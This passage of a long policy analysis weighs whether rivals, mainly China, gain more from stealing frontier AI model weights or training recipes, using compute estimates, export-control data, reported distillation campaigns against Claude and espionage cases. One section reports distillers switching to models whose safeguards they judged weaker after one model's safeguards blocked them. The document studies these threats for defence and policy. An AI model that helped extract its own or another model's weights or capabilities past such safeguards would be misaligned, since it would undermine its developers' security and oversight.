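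ChinaTalk's model gives similar results. It estimates that rented chips make up about a fifth of China's supply (1.2 million H100-equivalents out of an implied total of around 6 million) and a third of the compute in clusters large enough for frontier training. ChinaTalk calls its numbers illustrative, and its April estimate for the rented share was more than a third. Miller, in *Jensen Huang or no Jensen Huang, China has an AI problem*, also estimates a fifth, and thought the share could reach a third next year as new data centres opened.

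Estimates of smuggling vary more. The IFP attributes 22% of China's compute to smuggling, which would be about 1 million H100-equivalents. Tom's Hardware cites an Epoch AI estimate of around a third, and possibly most. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports, from its own data, that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. If an H100 and its share of the server and cooling draw 1.4 kilowatts, that is also about 1 million H100-equivalents, or more if many of the chips are newer.

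Direct evidence covers only part of this. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. At $30,000 a chip, the difference would buy about 100,000 H100s. The non-profit C4ADS, which counted only shipments whose records named the chips, traced $13.4 million of them through Southeast Asia between 2022 and 2025. Nvidia's accounts attribute 2.2% of revenue to Chinese customers, but the research firm DIGITIMES estimates that China provides 15–25% of Nvidia's data-centre business when diverted chips, rented chips and Chinese companies' own foreign data centres are included, according to 聯合新聞網's *輝達霸權拉警報！2027年AI加速器市占恐剩33% Google急追*.

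Chinese AI chip production is still small. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, will produce roughly 25 times less total compute than Nvidia. *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* (Heffernan, 2026) relays an estimate that only 26% of the chips made on the most advanced process at SMIC, Huawei's manufacturer, are usable, compared with 90% at the Taiwanese company TSMC. Memory is another bottleneck. *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* (Hindustan Times) reports that the Chinese memory maker CXMT can use only a fifth of the AI-chip memory it produces.

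Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) has the newest projections comparing China with the United States. CSIS's older *Securing the AGI Laurel* counts chips of all kinds without adjusting for speed, which overstates China's relative position because its chips are slower.

| Source | What it compares | US lead over China |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS | Number of AI chips, end of 2025 | 3 times |
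| Rhodium Group | Installed compute, 2027, without strict enforcement | 6 to 7 times |
| Rhodium Group | Installed compute, 2027, with strict enforcement | 12 times |
| IFP, via ServerNews | Compute for training, 2026 | about 16 times |
| Rhodium Group | Installed compute, 2030, all scenarios | 3 to 17 times |

80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* applies the sixteenfold figure to all of China's AI computing power. That can hardly be right if China has 4.6 million H100-equivalents. The United States would then have over 70 million, but Epoch AI recently estimated that the whole world had around 20 million. ServerNews applies the figure only to computing power used for training, which is more plausible.

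China is therefore compute-constrained but far from compute-poor. A run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 43,000 H100s for 90 days, which is 1% of the IFP's total. By ChinaTalk's comparison, Chinese companies rent about as much computing power abroad as Anthropic was using at the end of 2025.

### China and a small state in the comparison

The comparison formula uses the ratio of the compute in the leader's largest training run to that in the rival's. Nobody publishes that ratio for the United States and China, so the gap in national compute serves as a proxy. If the leader's run is 100 units, China's largest run would be 33 units at a gap of 3, 17 at a gap of 6 and about 6 at a gap of 16. Epoch AI's estimate that DeepSeek's R1 took about a tenth of the compute of OpenAI's o1 falls within this range. By this formula, stolen weights would give China a model trained with 3 to 16 times as much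 effective compute as one it could train from a stolen recipe.

The earlier tables assumed that every rival starts with the baseline recipe, but this is clearly wrong for China, whose labs make most of the best open-weight models. What China could have without theft is roughly the best model its own labs can make. The IFP puts that model about 6.5 months behind the American frontier. If the field's effective compute grows 15-fold a year, as assumed before, the gain from stolen weights is

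15^(6.5/12) ≈ 4.3

Dividing this by the gap in compute gives the gain from the recipe, because

m_L ÷ m_R = (E_L ÷ E_R) ÷ (C_L ÷ C_R)

where E_R is the effective compute of China's best model and m_R is the multiplier of its recipe. A result below 1 would mean that the Chinese recipe already gets more out of each operation than the American one.

| Gap in compute | Gain from weights | Gain from recipe | Gain from recipe if distillation gave China a factor of 3 |
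|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.3 | 1.4 | 4.3 |
| 6 | 4.3 | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| 16 | 4.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

The figures in the third column are surprising and probably too low, because they credit Chinese recipes with everything that makes Chinese models good, including what their developers gain from distillation, or training on the outputs of American models. The IFP names distillation as a key reason for the short lag, and Epoch AI tentatively thinks it can cut the compute needed several-fold. The last column removes a factor of 3 for distillation, assuming that a lab with a stolen recipe would keep distilling. If public tests overstate how good Chinese models are, their true lag is longer and both gains are larger.

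On these figures, an American pretraining recipe would give a leading Chinese lab between no gain and a fourfold gain, with a middle estimate of about twofold. That is lower than the middle estimate of fourfold suggested earlier for a rival that already trains good models. In every row, the weights are at least as valuable as the recipe.

China could narrow the gap a lot by concentrating its chips in one project, and CSIS argues that whether it can concentrate enough of them matters more than the national total. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A Chinese project with a third of the country's chips would have been nearly as large, and the recipe would have been worth about as much to it as the weights. In practice, no single run could use all of China's chips, because they belong to competing companies, come from several makers and are partly abroad. The American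 labs have also kept growing since the end of 2025.

#### A state with few chips

Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists the other countries whose companies the rental rule covers, all under an American arms embargo, including Iran, North Korea, Belarus and Cuba. A company from one of them could still rent up to about 760 H100s without needing a licence, if it found a provider willing to rent to it. In 90 days those chips perform about 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations, a little over half of what it took to train DeepSeek-V3 and less than 2% of a 10²⁶-operation training run. Weights stolen from a run of that size would give the state a model with nearly sixty times the effective compute it could reach with the same recipe. The 760 chips could also run about 450 copies of the stolen model, using the lower of the earlier estimates.

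Most small states are not on the list. They have few chips because they haven't spent the money, and the November rule leaves them mostly free to buy more. Export controls therefore hardly change whether weights or training recipes are more useful for them to steal. With or without the controls, weights are more useful.

### Less compute for training

Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement would double the American lead in 2027, from 6 times to 12 times. If China's largest training run were half the size and its methods stayed the same, its best model would have half the effective compute, and the gain from stolen weights would rise from 4.3-fold to 8.7-fold. The gain from a stolen recipe would not change, because it depends only on how that recipe compares with China's own. At the assumed rate of progress, the halving would add about three months to China's lag, increasing it from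 6.5 months to between nine and ten.

ChinaTalk estimates the effect differently, as the delay before China's frontier compute reaches a given level. By its estimate, each ten percentage points of rented compute that the rule stops adds a little more than a month of delay by the end of 2028. It expects the gap between models to be smaller than the gap in compute, partly because of distillation and possible theft of weights. It also asks whether attempts to steal weights and learn about algorithms will now intensify.

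But a lab that loses half its chips may not halve its final training run. At MiniMax and Z.ai, the final runs took only 12% to 23% of research and development spending, so a lab could keep the run at full size and cut its experiments instead. Its models would not suffer at first, but it would discover new methods more slowly, so a stolen recipe would become more valuable to it each month. This is probably the most important way export controls favour the theft of recipes, because a stolen recipe replaces experiments.

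Chinese companies' actions so far don't show clearly which they will cut. Tencent's president has said that training of its Hunyuan models will slow down and updates will come later. Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) has not yet released GLM-5.5, which it had planned for November, and JoongAng reports that the new rule could delay it until early 2027 or later. Moonshot gave up a $150 million deal to lease data-centre space in Indonesia. Delays like these suggest that labs are spreading their training runs over a longer period, which keeps the runs the same size but increases the lag.

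Large Chinese AI companies can withstand export controls better than small ones. Hindustan Times reports that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to hold large stocks of Nvidia chips and get first access to the best Chinese ones, while DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai have to keep releasing models to raise money. A small lab that faces collapse without a new model might badly want stolen weights, because it could distil them into a model of its own. A state agency working for all these companies would have more use for recipes, which it could give to each company to use with whatever chips that company had.

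### Less compute for inference

A thief with fewer chips can run proportionally fewer copies of a model. If China lost all of its rented compute, it would lose about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, enough to run about 650,000 copies at the low estimate of 590 per thousand chips. Few of those copies would have been of a stolen model, because a thief would be rash to load stolen weights onto a foreign provider's machines. But the loss would still leave fewer chips for running a stolen model, because the work Chinese companies now do abroad would compete for chips at home.

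How much export controls reduce the value of stolen weights depends on what the thief wants them for. A Chinese intelligence service would need only 1% of the remaining 3.5 million chips to run about 20,000 copies, ample for espionage and hacking. A commercial service or automated research would have to take chips from other work. ChinaTalk makes the same point about the new rule, whose threshold is low enough to cover large inference deployments as well as training runs. So export controls do little to protect against narrow uses of stolen weights, but rather more to protect against broad ones.

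#### Chips that suit inference better than training

The chips that export controls let through tend to be better at running models than at training them. Training depends heavily on arithmetic speed and on fast links between thousands of chips, while generating text one token at a time depends more on how fast a chip can read its own memory. The H20 has about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed but slightly faster memory. A million H20s would therefore provide about as much arithmetic for training as 150,000 H100s, but could generate text about as fast as a million H100s.

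The H200 is a less extreme case. It is as good as an H100 for training, though two generations behind Nvidia's latest chips, and it has more memory, so 15 H200s can hold a trillion-weight model that needs 25 H100s. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Global Times, 2026) quotes Chen Jing, a Chinese technology analyst who considers inference the chip's main strength. If China let in all 600,000 of the H200s reportedly in Hong Kong, they could run at least 350,000 copies of a stolen model but would add only about 13% to the IFP's estimate of China's compute.

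A licensing policy that admits such chips raises the value of stolen weights more than that of a stolen pretraining recipe. The chips also help with reinforcement learning, where generating attempts takes most of the computing, so a stolen post-training recipe would become more valuable too. Beijing has reduced the effect by keeping most of the licensed chips out. Lohn attributes this to a policy of promoting Chinese suppliers even if that causes shortages.

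Chinese chips have the same bias. On 1 December DeepSeek published the production code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips, along with two hours of measurements from live use (Freedom Bunker's *China's Tech Giants Redirect 2027 Chip Budgets Home* (2026)). In that period, 97% of the text users sent was text the servers had already processed, which takes far less computing than new text, so the measurements are weak evidence of how the system handles harder work. But anyone who stole an American model could adapt the published code to run that model on Huawei's machines.

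### Recipes written for other chips

Weights are easier to move between types of chip than a training recipe is. Some of the recipe does not depend on hardware, such as how to filter data, set reinforcement-learning tasks, or balance the size of the model against the amount of text. The rest, which a lab works out for a particular maker's systems, covers how to spread a model over thousands of chips, which number formats to use, and how to keep chips from sitting idle while they wait for one another.

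Huawei makes up for its slower chips by linking many more of them into each system than Nvidia does. According to Heffernan, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip, has about seven times the raw speed of Huawei's Ascend 950. Somala and Bye describe Huawei's plans to link even more chips together. A training recipe that splits a model across 72 fast chips would have to be redesigned for a much larger number of slower ones, with more traffic between them.

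Suppose, as an invented example, that a Chinese lab's own recipe achieves 30% of peak speed on Ascend chips, while an American recipe with a multiplier of 4 achieves only 20%. With the stolen recipe, the lab would do a third fewer operations in the same time, so its real gain would be 2.7-fold rather than 4-fold. The lab would recover some of the loss by tuning, but that takes engineers and experiments.

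Chinese companies have reportedly had mixed results training on Huawei's chips. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), a paper by Huawei researchers, describes training a model with 718 billion weights on about 6,000 Ascend chips at 30% of peak speed, after choosing a model design that suited the hardware. In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepSeek had persistent technical problems trying to train its next model on Ascend chips and went back to Nvidia's, keeping Huawei's for inference. ChinaTalk cites an analysis in which the former OpenAI researcher Will DePue found signs of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese labs.

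The November rule will force more of this work onto Chinese hardware. According to Hindustan Times, Alibaba will increasingly train its Qwen models on chips from its subsidiary T-Head. Tencent may move up to half of its 2027 Nvidia budget to Chinese suppliers, and ByteDance plans to spend more on chips of its own design. Huawei says the Ascend 960DT, a chip it designed for training, will be available in early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule.

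American labs are changing their hardware too. DIGITIMES expects specialised chips such as Google's TPUs, which Anthropic and Meta also buy, to make up about 60% of the AI chips shipped worldwide in 2027. So more of what American labs know will be about machines that nobody in China can buy. For a thief in Beijing, the parts of a recipe about data and reinforcement learning will probably become more useful each year, and the parts about running a big cluster less useful.

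### The argument from scarcity

The analysis so far suggests that a shortage of chips makes weights the better target, but a shortage can also make a recipe that cuts compute needs fourfold more valuable. At $2.50 per H100-hour, a training run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $230 million, and quadrupling it costs another $700 million. A company that can buy as many chips as it likes would pay at most that $700 million to use the recipe for a single run, because it could get the same model by renting more chips. For a company that can't buy more chips, the recipe is worth whatever the better model is worth to it.

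This holds when the rival can't get more chips, has money and a use for a better model, and has a recipe clearly worse than the one it steals. China meets the first condition only in part. Its companies have bought smuggled chips on a large scale, and a consultant quoted by Hindustan Times expects middlemen to offer computing capacity in places such as Japan or Kazakhstan. The black-market price of compute, though higher than the ordinary price, therefore limits what a stolen recipe is worth to a Chinese buyer.

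Scarcity raises the value of weights by the same reasoning. A rival that can't buy chips can't match the leader's model by adding computing power. Stolen weights give it the equivalent of a training run 3 to 16 times the size of its largest, while the recipe in this example gives it the equivalent of one 4 times the size. A constrained state would therefore value a recipe more than a rival free to buy chips would. But this shows that the state would prefer the recipe to the weights only if the leader's run exceeds its own by less than the recipe's multiplier, or if it cares more about later models than the next one.

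The second condition is hard to judge. Scarcity gives a country a reason to find efficient methods of its own. DeepSeek is the usual example, and CSIS expects China to look for algorithms that need so little compute that American controls matter less. If this has already happened, China's recipes are about as good as America's and there is little left to steal, which could explain the low figures in the table above. The figures could also be low because Chinese labs have caught up by distilling American models, while their own methods are still behind. In that case a stolen recipe would be worth a several-fold gain, and more still if American labs managed to stop the distillation. Only a large Chinese model trained without any American outputs would show which explanation is right.

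A moderate chip shortage may lead a lab to improve its methods, but a severe one leaves too little computing power for the research that produces them. If the new rule causes a severe shortage, China's own recipes will fall behind, and American ones will become more attractive to steal for as long as China has enough chips to use them.

Critics of the controls also expect tighter chip limits to speed up Huawei's development and end China's dependence on American hardware. In Rhodium Group's 2030 scenarios with strict enforcement, the American lead in computing power falls to 5 times if Chinese chip production expands well and rises to 17 times if it doesn't. Even at 5 times, stolen weights would give China a better model on the day of the theft than a stolen recipe would. Aschenbrenner's view that the recipe is more valuable depends on China outbuilding the United States, which doesn't happen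 by 2030 in any scenario Rhodium Group considered.

### The theft in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Romeo Dean and colleagues, is a widely read scenario of how AI might develop, in which China steals model weights. Dean also wrote a security forecast to support it. In the scenario, Chinese spies take algorithmic secrets from American labs more or less continuously. Early in 2027 they steal the weights of Agent-2, an unreleased model that the leading American company uses to speed up its own research. China's leaders had considered stealing an earlier model but waited because they expected to get only one chance at such a theft.

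The scenario gives China about 12% of the world's AI compute in 2026 and devotes nearly half of that to a single national project. The first figure has held up well. Rhodium Group estimates that without strict enforcement of export controls, the United States will have six to seven times as much AI compute as China in 2027, which would make China's share of the two countries' total 12–14%. With strict enforcement, it would be about 8%. The second figure has not come true, at least in public. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance still set their own chip budgets, and each is turning to a different set of Chinese suppliers.

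China's choice to steal a model in the story fits this comparison. It has too little compute to overtake the leader with the leader's methods, but plenty to run many copies of a stolen model, and it could not download that model or buy access to it. The story predates the H200 licences and the limits on rented compute. Those limits make the weights of such a model more attractive to China, but also leave it fewer chips for the experiments that would turn a research model into faster progress.

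## Checking the estimates against what rivals have taken or hired for

If these estimates are right, rivals with few chips should go after finished models, and companies with as much compute as the leader should go after know-how. Chinese labs should want recipes mainly if their own methods have fallen behind. Lawsuits, criminal cases, company disclosures and government warnings offer some evidence of what rivals have actually sought, but most of it comes from the companies that were targeted or from their governments.

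### What Chinese labs took from American models

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models, which it doesn't sell in China. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the three companies made over 16 million exchanges (a request and the model's answer) with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax made more than 13 million, mostly about writing code and using software tools, and Moonshot made 3.4 million on a wider range of tasks. DeepSeek made only about 150,000. In some of those it had Claude grade answers, and a lab can use such grades as the reward in reinforcement learning.

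MiniMax seems to have cared a great deal about having the newest model. When Anthropic released one during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. This fits the estimate that a released model loses most of its value to a rival within months.

The campaigns then grew. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers further campaigns by seven Chinese labs and gives volumes for five.

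| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day | What it was after, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million | Reasoning on long tasks and software engineering |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 | Reasoning; answers to serve to its own customers |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 | Reasoning; answers to serve to its own customers |
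| Z.ai | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 | Reasoning, grading and hacking skills |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 | Better versions of its users' coding sessions |

The daily rates are easier to compare than the totals, but a rate measured over a short period may reflect a campaign's peak. The count for Alibaba also rose quickly. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* describes a letter to two senators in which Anthropic put Alibaba's exchanges between April and June at 28.8 million.

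Most of these labs are short of compute. DeepSeek's trouble with training on Huawei chips delayed its V4 model, and Lawfare relays a Chinese blogger's claim that V4 handles only text because of "constraints on computing power and cash". But Alibaba is believed to hold a large stock of Nvidia chips, and it ran by far the largest distillation campaign. The volumes fit better with the idea that outputs are worth more to a lab that has plenty of chips to train on them. If labs distilled mainly to make up for missing chips, the labs with the fewest chips should have done it most. The evidence is weak, though, because it covers only the five campaigns that one company detected.

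Outsiders can't check the attributions, which Anthropic made with "high confidence" from account and network data that it has not published in full. Anthropic also competes with these labs and supports export controls. In September the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency made similar accusations in a joint advisory that named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the agencies traced the campaigns back to at least late 2024 and listed GPT, Gemini and Grok as targets as well as Claude. The agencies may have relied partly on what the American labs told them, so their advisory may not be fully independent support.

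### Why outputs lie between weights and recipes

A company that distils a model gets training data, which a thief with only the recipe lacks. It does not get the model's weights or the training recipe.

Like a thief with the weights, a distiller can put questions to a better model than its own. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek even passed some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, and Moonshot did this with almost 300,000 requests in ten days. But the developer can watch the traffic, refuse requests and close accounts, and it hides most of the model's reasoning. The distiller also sees only the words the model chose. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a newsletter article by one of the builders of the open model Olmo 3, points out that distillation in its original, technical sense trains the student to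 match the teacher's whole probability distribution. A thief with the weights would have the information this requires, which companies that sell access don't expose.

In other ways outputs are more like a recipe, because a lab can reuse them for its next model but gets no benefit until it trains something with them. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a small example from November 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to improve Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. They warned that relying too heavily on the technique could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

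The amounts of computing involved are small. Interconnects assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which puts the February total for Moonshot and MiniMax at 150 to 400 billion tokens. If Alibaba's exchanges were as long, it collected 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens between May and July. At 820 tokens a second, the speed estimated earlier for a Claude model on an H100, 240 chips could produce 1.5 trillion tokens in 90 days. At a tenth of that speed, producing 3.8 trillion in the same time would take about 5,900 chips, which is little more than 0.1% of the Institute for Progress's estimate of China's computing power.

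Alibaba could surely have found that many chips, but they could not have given it answers from a model better than its own. A thief also gets such answers from stolen weights. Interconnects calls distillation "a shortcut to more compute", which seems to describe smaller labs better. The Olmo 3 team, for example, used millions of GPU hours to produce synthetic data and couldn't have afforded the chips itself.

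Training on the outputs doesn't take many chips either. At six operations per weight per token, one pass over 400 billion tokens with a model that uses 100 billion weights for each token takes 2.4 × 10²³ operations, or about 100 H100s for 90 days. On these figures, chips hardly limit the copying itself, although Anthropic argued in February that extraction at scale requires advanced chips and that export controls therefore limit distillation as well as training. The lab is limited by chips in the work around the copying, because it must first pretrain a model good enough to learn from the outputs. It must also run its own reinforcement learning, in which, as Interconnects explains, the student model has to write the attempts itself.

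### How much the labs gained

Nobody has published a good measurement of how much distillation has helped rivals. Interconnects considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible but thinks MiniMax and Moonshot collected enough to improve their post-training noticeably, since the comparable dataset for Olmo 3 had only 20 billion tokens. It still doubts that distillation was crucial to these labs, because using another model's outputs well is a research problem of its own, and training on them sometimes makes a model worse. Anthropic takes the opposite view, reporting that in its own research distillation gave "significant uplift" in coding and reasoning from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, but it gives no figures.

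The American agencies went further and took the scale of the campaigns as a sign that distillation is a critical part of China's industrial policy for AI, CyberScoop reports. The scale is evidence that the labs expected some benefit, but because requests are cheap, it doesn't show how large the benefit was. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which argues for sanctions against the labs, concedes that the public record doesn't yet show how central distillation is to any one lab's development.

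Z.ai's case is a partial test of these estimates. According to Anthropic, Z.ai ran a campaign to copy the hacking skills of leading American models before it released GLM-5.3. GLM-5.3 was still six to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking, about as far behind as its predecessor had been on the harder tests. The campaign may have achieved little, or it may have kept Z.ai from falling further behind while those models improved quickly.

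Some of the labs also used Claude for research, which matters because, as noted earlier, rivals with a great deal of compute gain the most from automating research. Alibaba used Claude to help build its infrastructure for model development, create reinforcement learning environments and work on model architecture. SenseTime used it to start and monitor training runs. These labs were using a service they had bought or obtained by fraud to improve their own recipes, and Anthropic doesn't estimate how much it helped.

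The countermeasures may provide a better test. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026), Anthropic claimed in October that new safeguards had left distillers with 90% to 99% less data to collect. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, had predicted in April that the abilities of distilled models might not hold up as such defences improved. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, one reason could be that distillation had been making up for weaker training recipes. This will be hard to measure, because limits on renting chips abroad took effect a few weeks after Anthropic's claim and should also lengthen the lag.

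### The official response and the unsettled law

Kratsios's prediction accompanied a White House memorandum of 23 April 2026, in which he accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. He also wrote, as quoted in Asia Times, that the resulting models "do not replicate the full performance of the original". The memorandum committed the administration to share information with American AI companies, develop defences with them and "explore" ways to hold the distillers accountable. The Next Web describes it as a non-binding policy statement, and the White House announced no sanctions with it.

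A day earlier, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. Under the bill, the executive branch would have 180 days to determine which foreign entities had carried out such campaigns, and would publish a list of them. The Commerce Department would decide whether to restrict exports to them, and the president could freeze their property. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, found that as of October the government had not put any Chinese company on the Entity List, its export blacklist, over distillation.

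None of the three accused companies had publicly answered Anthropic's February allegations when TechInformed covered them, but China's government responded on their behalf. Its embassy called the claim in the memorandum "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), in the state-run *Global Times*, reports that after the September advisory the Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless and distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use. The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms on that pretext. Chinese officials had been slightly more flexible in private. At a meeting in Chengdu in July, according to the Reuters investigation, they said they were open to acting where distillation amounted to theft of intellectual property, but they made no concrete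 commitments.

The law does not clearly support either side. Reuters states that distillation is not illegal. Anthropic calls it a legitimate method and objects to labs that use it covertly and without permission, which breaks the terms that customers accept. *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026) notes that current export controls don't cover unauthorised distillation at scale. American officials told their Chinese counterparts that some of the activity could amount to theft of intellectual property. Anthropic also alleges that some of the proxy services used stolen payment cards and access keys, which is a crime whatever courts decide about distillation.

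This uncertainty makes it harder to infer the labs' preferences from the campaigns. A lab that distils Claude risks losing its accounts and perhaps being blacklisted, while a spy who copies weights or documents risks prison. Rivals would therefore often choose outputs over weights even if they valued the weights much more.

### A Google engineer and the designs of AI chips

The clearest legal finding concerns stolen documents about AI hardware, not weights or a training recipe. Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports that on 29 January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. FDD's *Justice Department Marks First Successful Prosecution of Chinese AI-Related Economic Espionage* (2026) describes the verdict as the first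 of its kind. Ding took more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents, according to SecureWorld's *Former Google Engineer Convicted of Stealing AI Trade Secrets for China* (2026). Tech Newsday's *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for China-linked startups* (2026) reports that they concerned Google's own AI chips (TPUs), graphics chips (GPUs) and the network cards that connect machines in a data centre. He used them to support two startups in China, one of which he had founded.

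These documents are about computing power, which export controls make scarce. Someone who knows how Google designs its chips and links thousands of them together could help China build more computing power, or get more out of what it has. That knowledge mostly raises C in the formula E = m × C, whereas a training recipe raises m. For a Chinese buyer whose training runs are a sixth the size of the leader's, a larger C could be worth more than a better recipe, particularly if Chinese recipes are already about as good as American ones.

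A startup could hardly have used most of this on its own. Making a chip from stolen designs takes an advanced factory, and methods for connecting thousands of chips are useful only to someone who has that many. The documents would have been worth far more to a company such as Huawei, so the computing power of the person who takes something may be a poor guide to its value. The jury's verdict on the espionage counts also means that it saw the Chinese government as a beneficiary.

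The case is weaker evidence that shortage drove Ding's choice of what to take. His job at Google was to write software that made GPUs more efficient for machine learning, so material on chips was the easiest for him to reach. Prosecutors said he began copying in May 2022, several months before the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Someone with the same plan who worked on training models might have taken a training recipe instead.

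### Compute-rich companies and the people they hired

Among companies that have plenty of chips, the public disputes are about hiring. Elon Musk's xAI, which Epoch AI lists as SpaceXAI, sued OpenAI in September 2025, accusing it of hiring away employees and encouraging them to bring confidential information, including source code. OpenAI had roughly three times as much compute as xAI at the end of 2025.

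Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's trade secret suit against OpenAI in February 2026, writing that xAI had pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI around the same time but not to any misconduct by OpenAI (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) quotes the order). In June she dismissed an amended version for good. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports that she found asking a new hire to talk about past work isn't the same as encouraging theft. Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) adds that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced a former senior engineer, Xuechen Li, to reveal anything about its Grok chatbot, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have done so.

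xAI also sued Li himself, and the FBI has been investigating whether he stole trade secrets to benefit OpenAI. Sarah Tishler of the law firm Beck Reed Riden said in February that success in the criminal case would give xAI a government-backed record of a theft. The question for OpenAI would then be what it knew and when. As things stand, the dispute doesn't show that a compute-rich lab sought a rival's recipe. It does show how a lab can gain know-how lawfully. People carry much of what they learned in their heads, and a company that can hire them has little reason to take the risk of stealing documents.

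Meta's hiring in 2025 fits the estimates better. After its Llama 4 models disappointed many developers that spring, Meta set up a new lab and recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, some of them on extremely large pay packages. It already had one of the world's largest stocks of AI chips. Mertens and colleagues, whose data end just before Llama 4, estimate that OpenAI's methods were about 2.2 times as efficient as Meta's. That ratio is very uncertain, but a company with many chips and less efficient methods would have had much to gain from better ones. If Meta spent $1 billion on a training run (an invented figure), using more chips to match the gain from OpenAI's methods would cost about $1.2 billion extra per run, enough to pay many researchers.

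Meta probably bought know-how in part because it wasn't short of compute, but there are other explanations. It may have wanted people who would have new ideas, which matter more over several years than anything they remembered from their old jobs. Hiring them also weakened competitors and gave Meta a chance to replace the leadership of a struggling project and reassure investors. No lab sells its weights, so Meta's choice isn't evidence of whether it would have preferred them.

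Meta released the first of its new Muse models in April 2026, about nine months after most of the hiring. Any improvement since Llama 4 could come from the new staff, a bigger training run, a year of published research or a change of management. Separating these effects would require knowing the compute and data behind both generations, and Meta hasn't published enough about Muse to do that.

### Weights, and the thefts nobody hears about

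None of these cases involves the theft of a frontier model's weights. Distillers took outputs, Ding took hardware documents, and xAI complained about source code and departing staff. This doesn't fit well with the estimate that weights are worth at least as much as a recipe to a Chinese lab, and a good deal more to a small state.

One explanation is that distillation gives a lab part of what it would get from the weights, at much lower risk, though only for publicly available models. Anthropic reports that it has not seen attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, but the public can't use either model, so distillers had no easy way to try. So the estimates predict the strongest interest in weights for unreleased models, where the public evidence is also poorest.

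The larger difficulty is that known cases are a biased sample. A company that sells access to a model can look for patterns in the requests it receives. A copied file may leave some trace, but a method that an engineer remembers leaves none. Suppose that rivals made ten attempts to get outputs, ten to get recipes and ten to get weights, and that the public would learn of 60%, 20% and 5% of these attempts, respectively. On average, the public would hear of six attempts on outputs and two on recipes, and probably none on weights, even though the rivals wanted all three equally.

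For the same reason, the absence of reports of stolen weights is only weak evidence that none have been stolen. An analyst who thought there was a 20% chance that some state had already stolen a frontier model, and a 30% chance that such a theft would have become public, should lower the first estimate only to about 15% if she finds no reports.

Companies also choose what to disclose. Anthropic wanted the government's help against distillation, which gave it a reason to publish large numbers. A lab that discovered that its best model had been stolen might want to keep quiet, for the sake of its customers and investors or because investigators asked it to.

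Rivals also take what is easy to reach. Z.ai first tried to distil hacking skills from Anthropic's Fable model and gave up when Fable's safeguards got in the way. According to Anthropic, its employees then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American lab's leading model, expressly because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. Anyone who saw only the second half would have thought Z.ai valued the older Claude model more than the newer one.

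## Judging whether a stolen recipe cancels a lead in compute

A government that counts on having more chips than its rivals will want to know whether one of them could wipe out that advantage by stealing a recipe. The leader's lead in effective compute is the product of a ratio of compute and a ratio of recipes:

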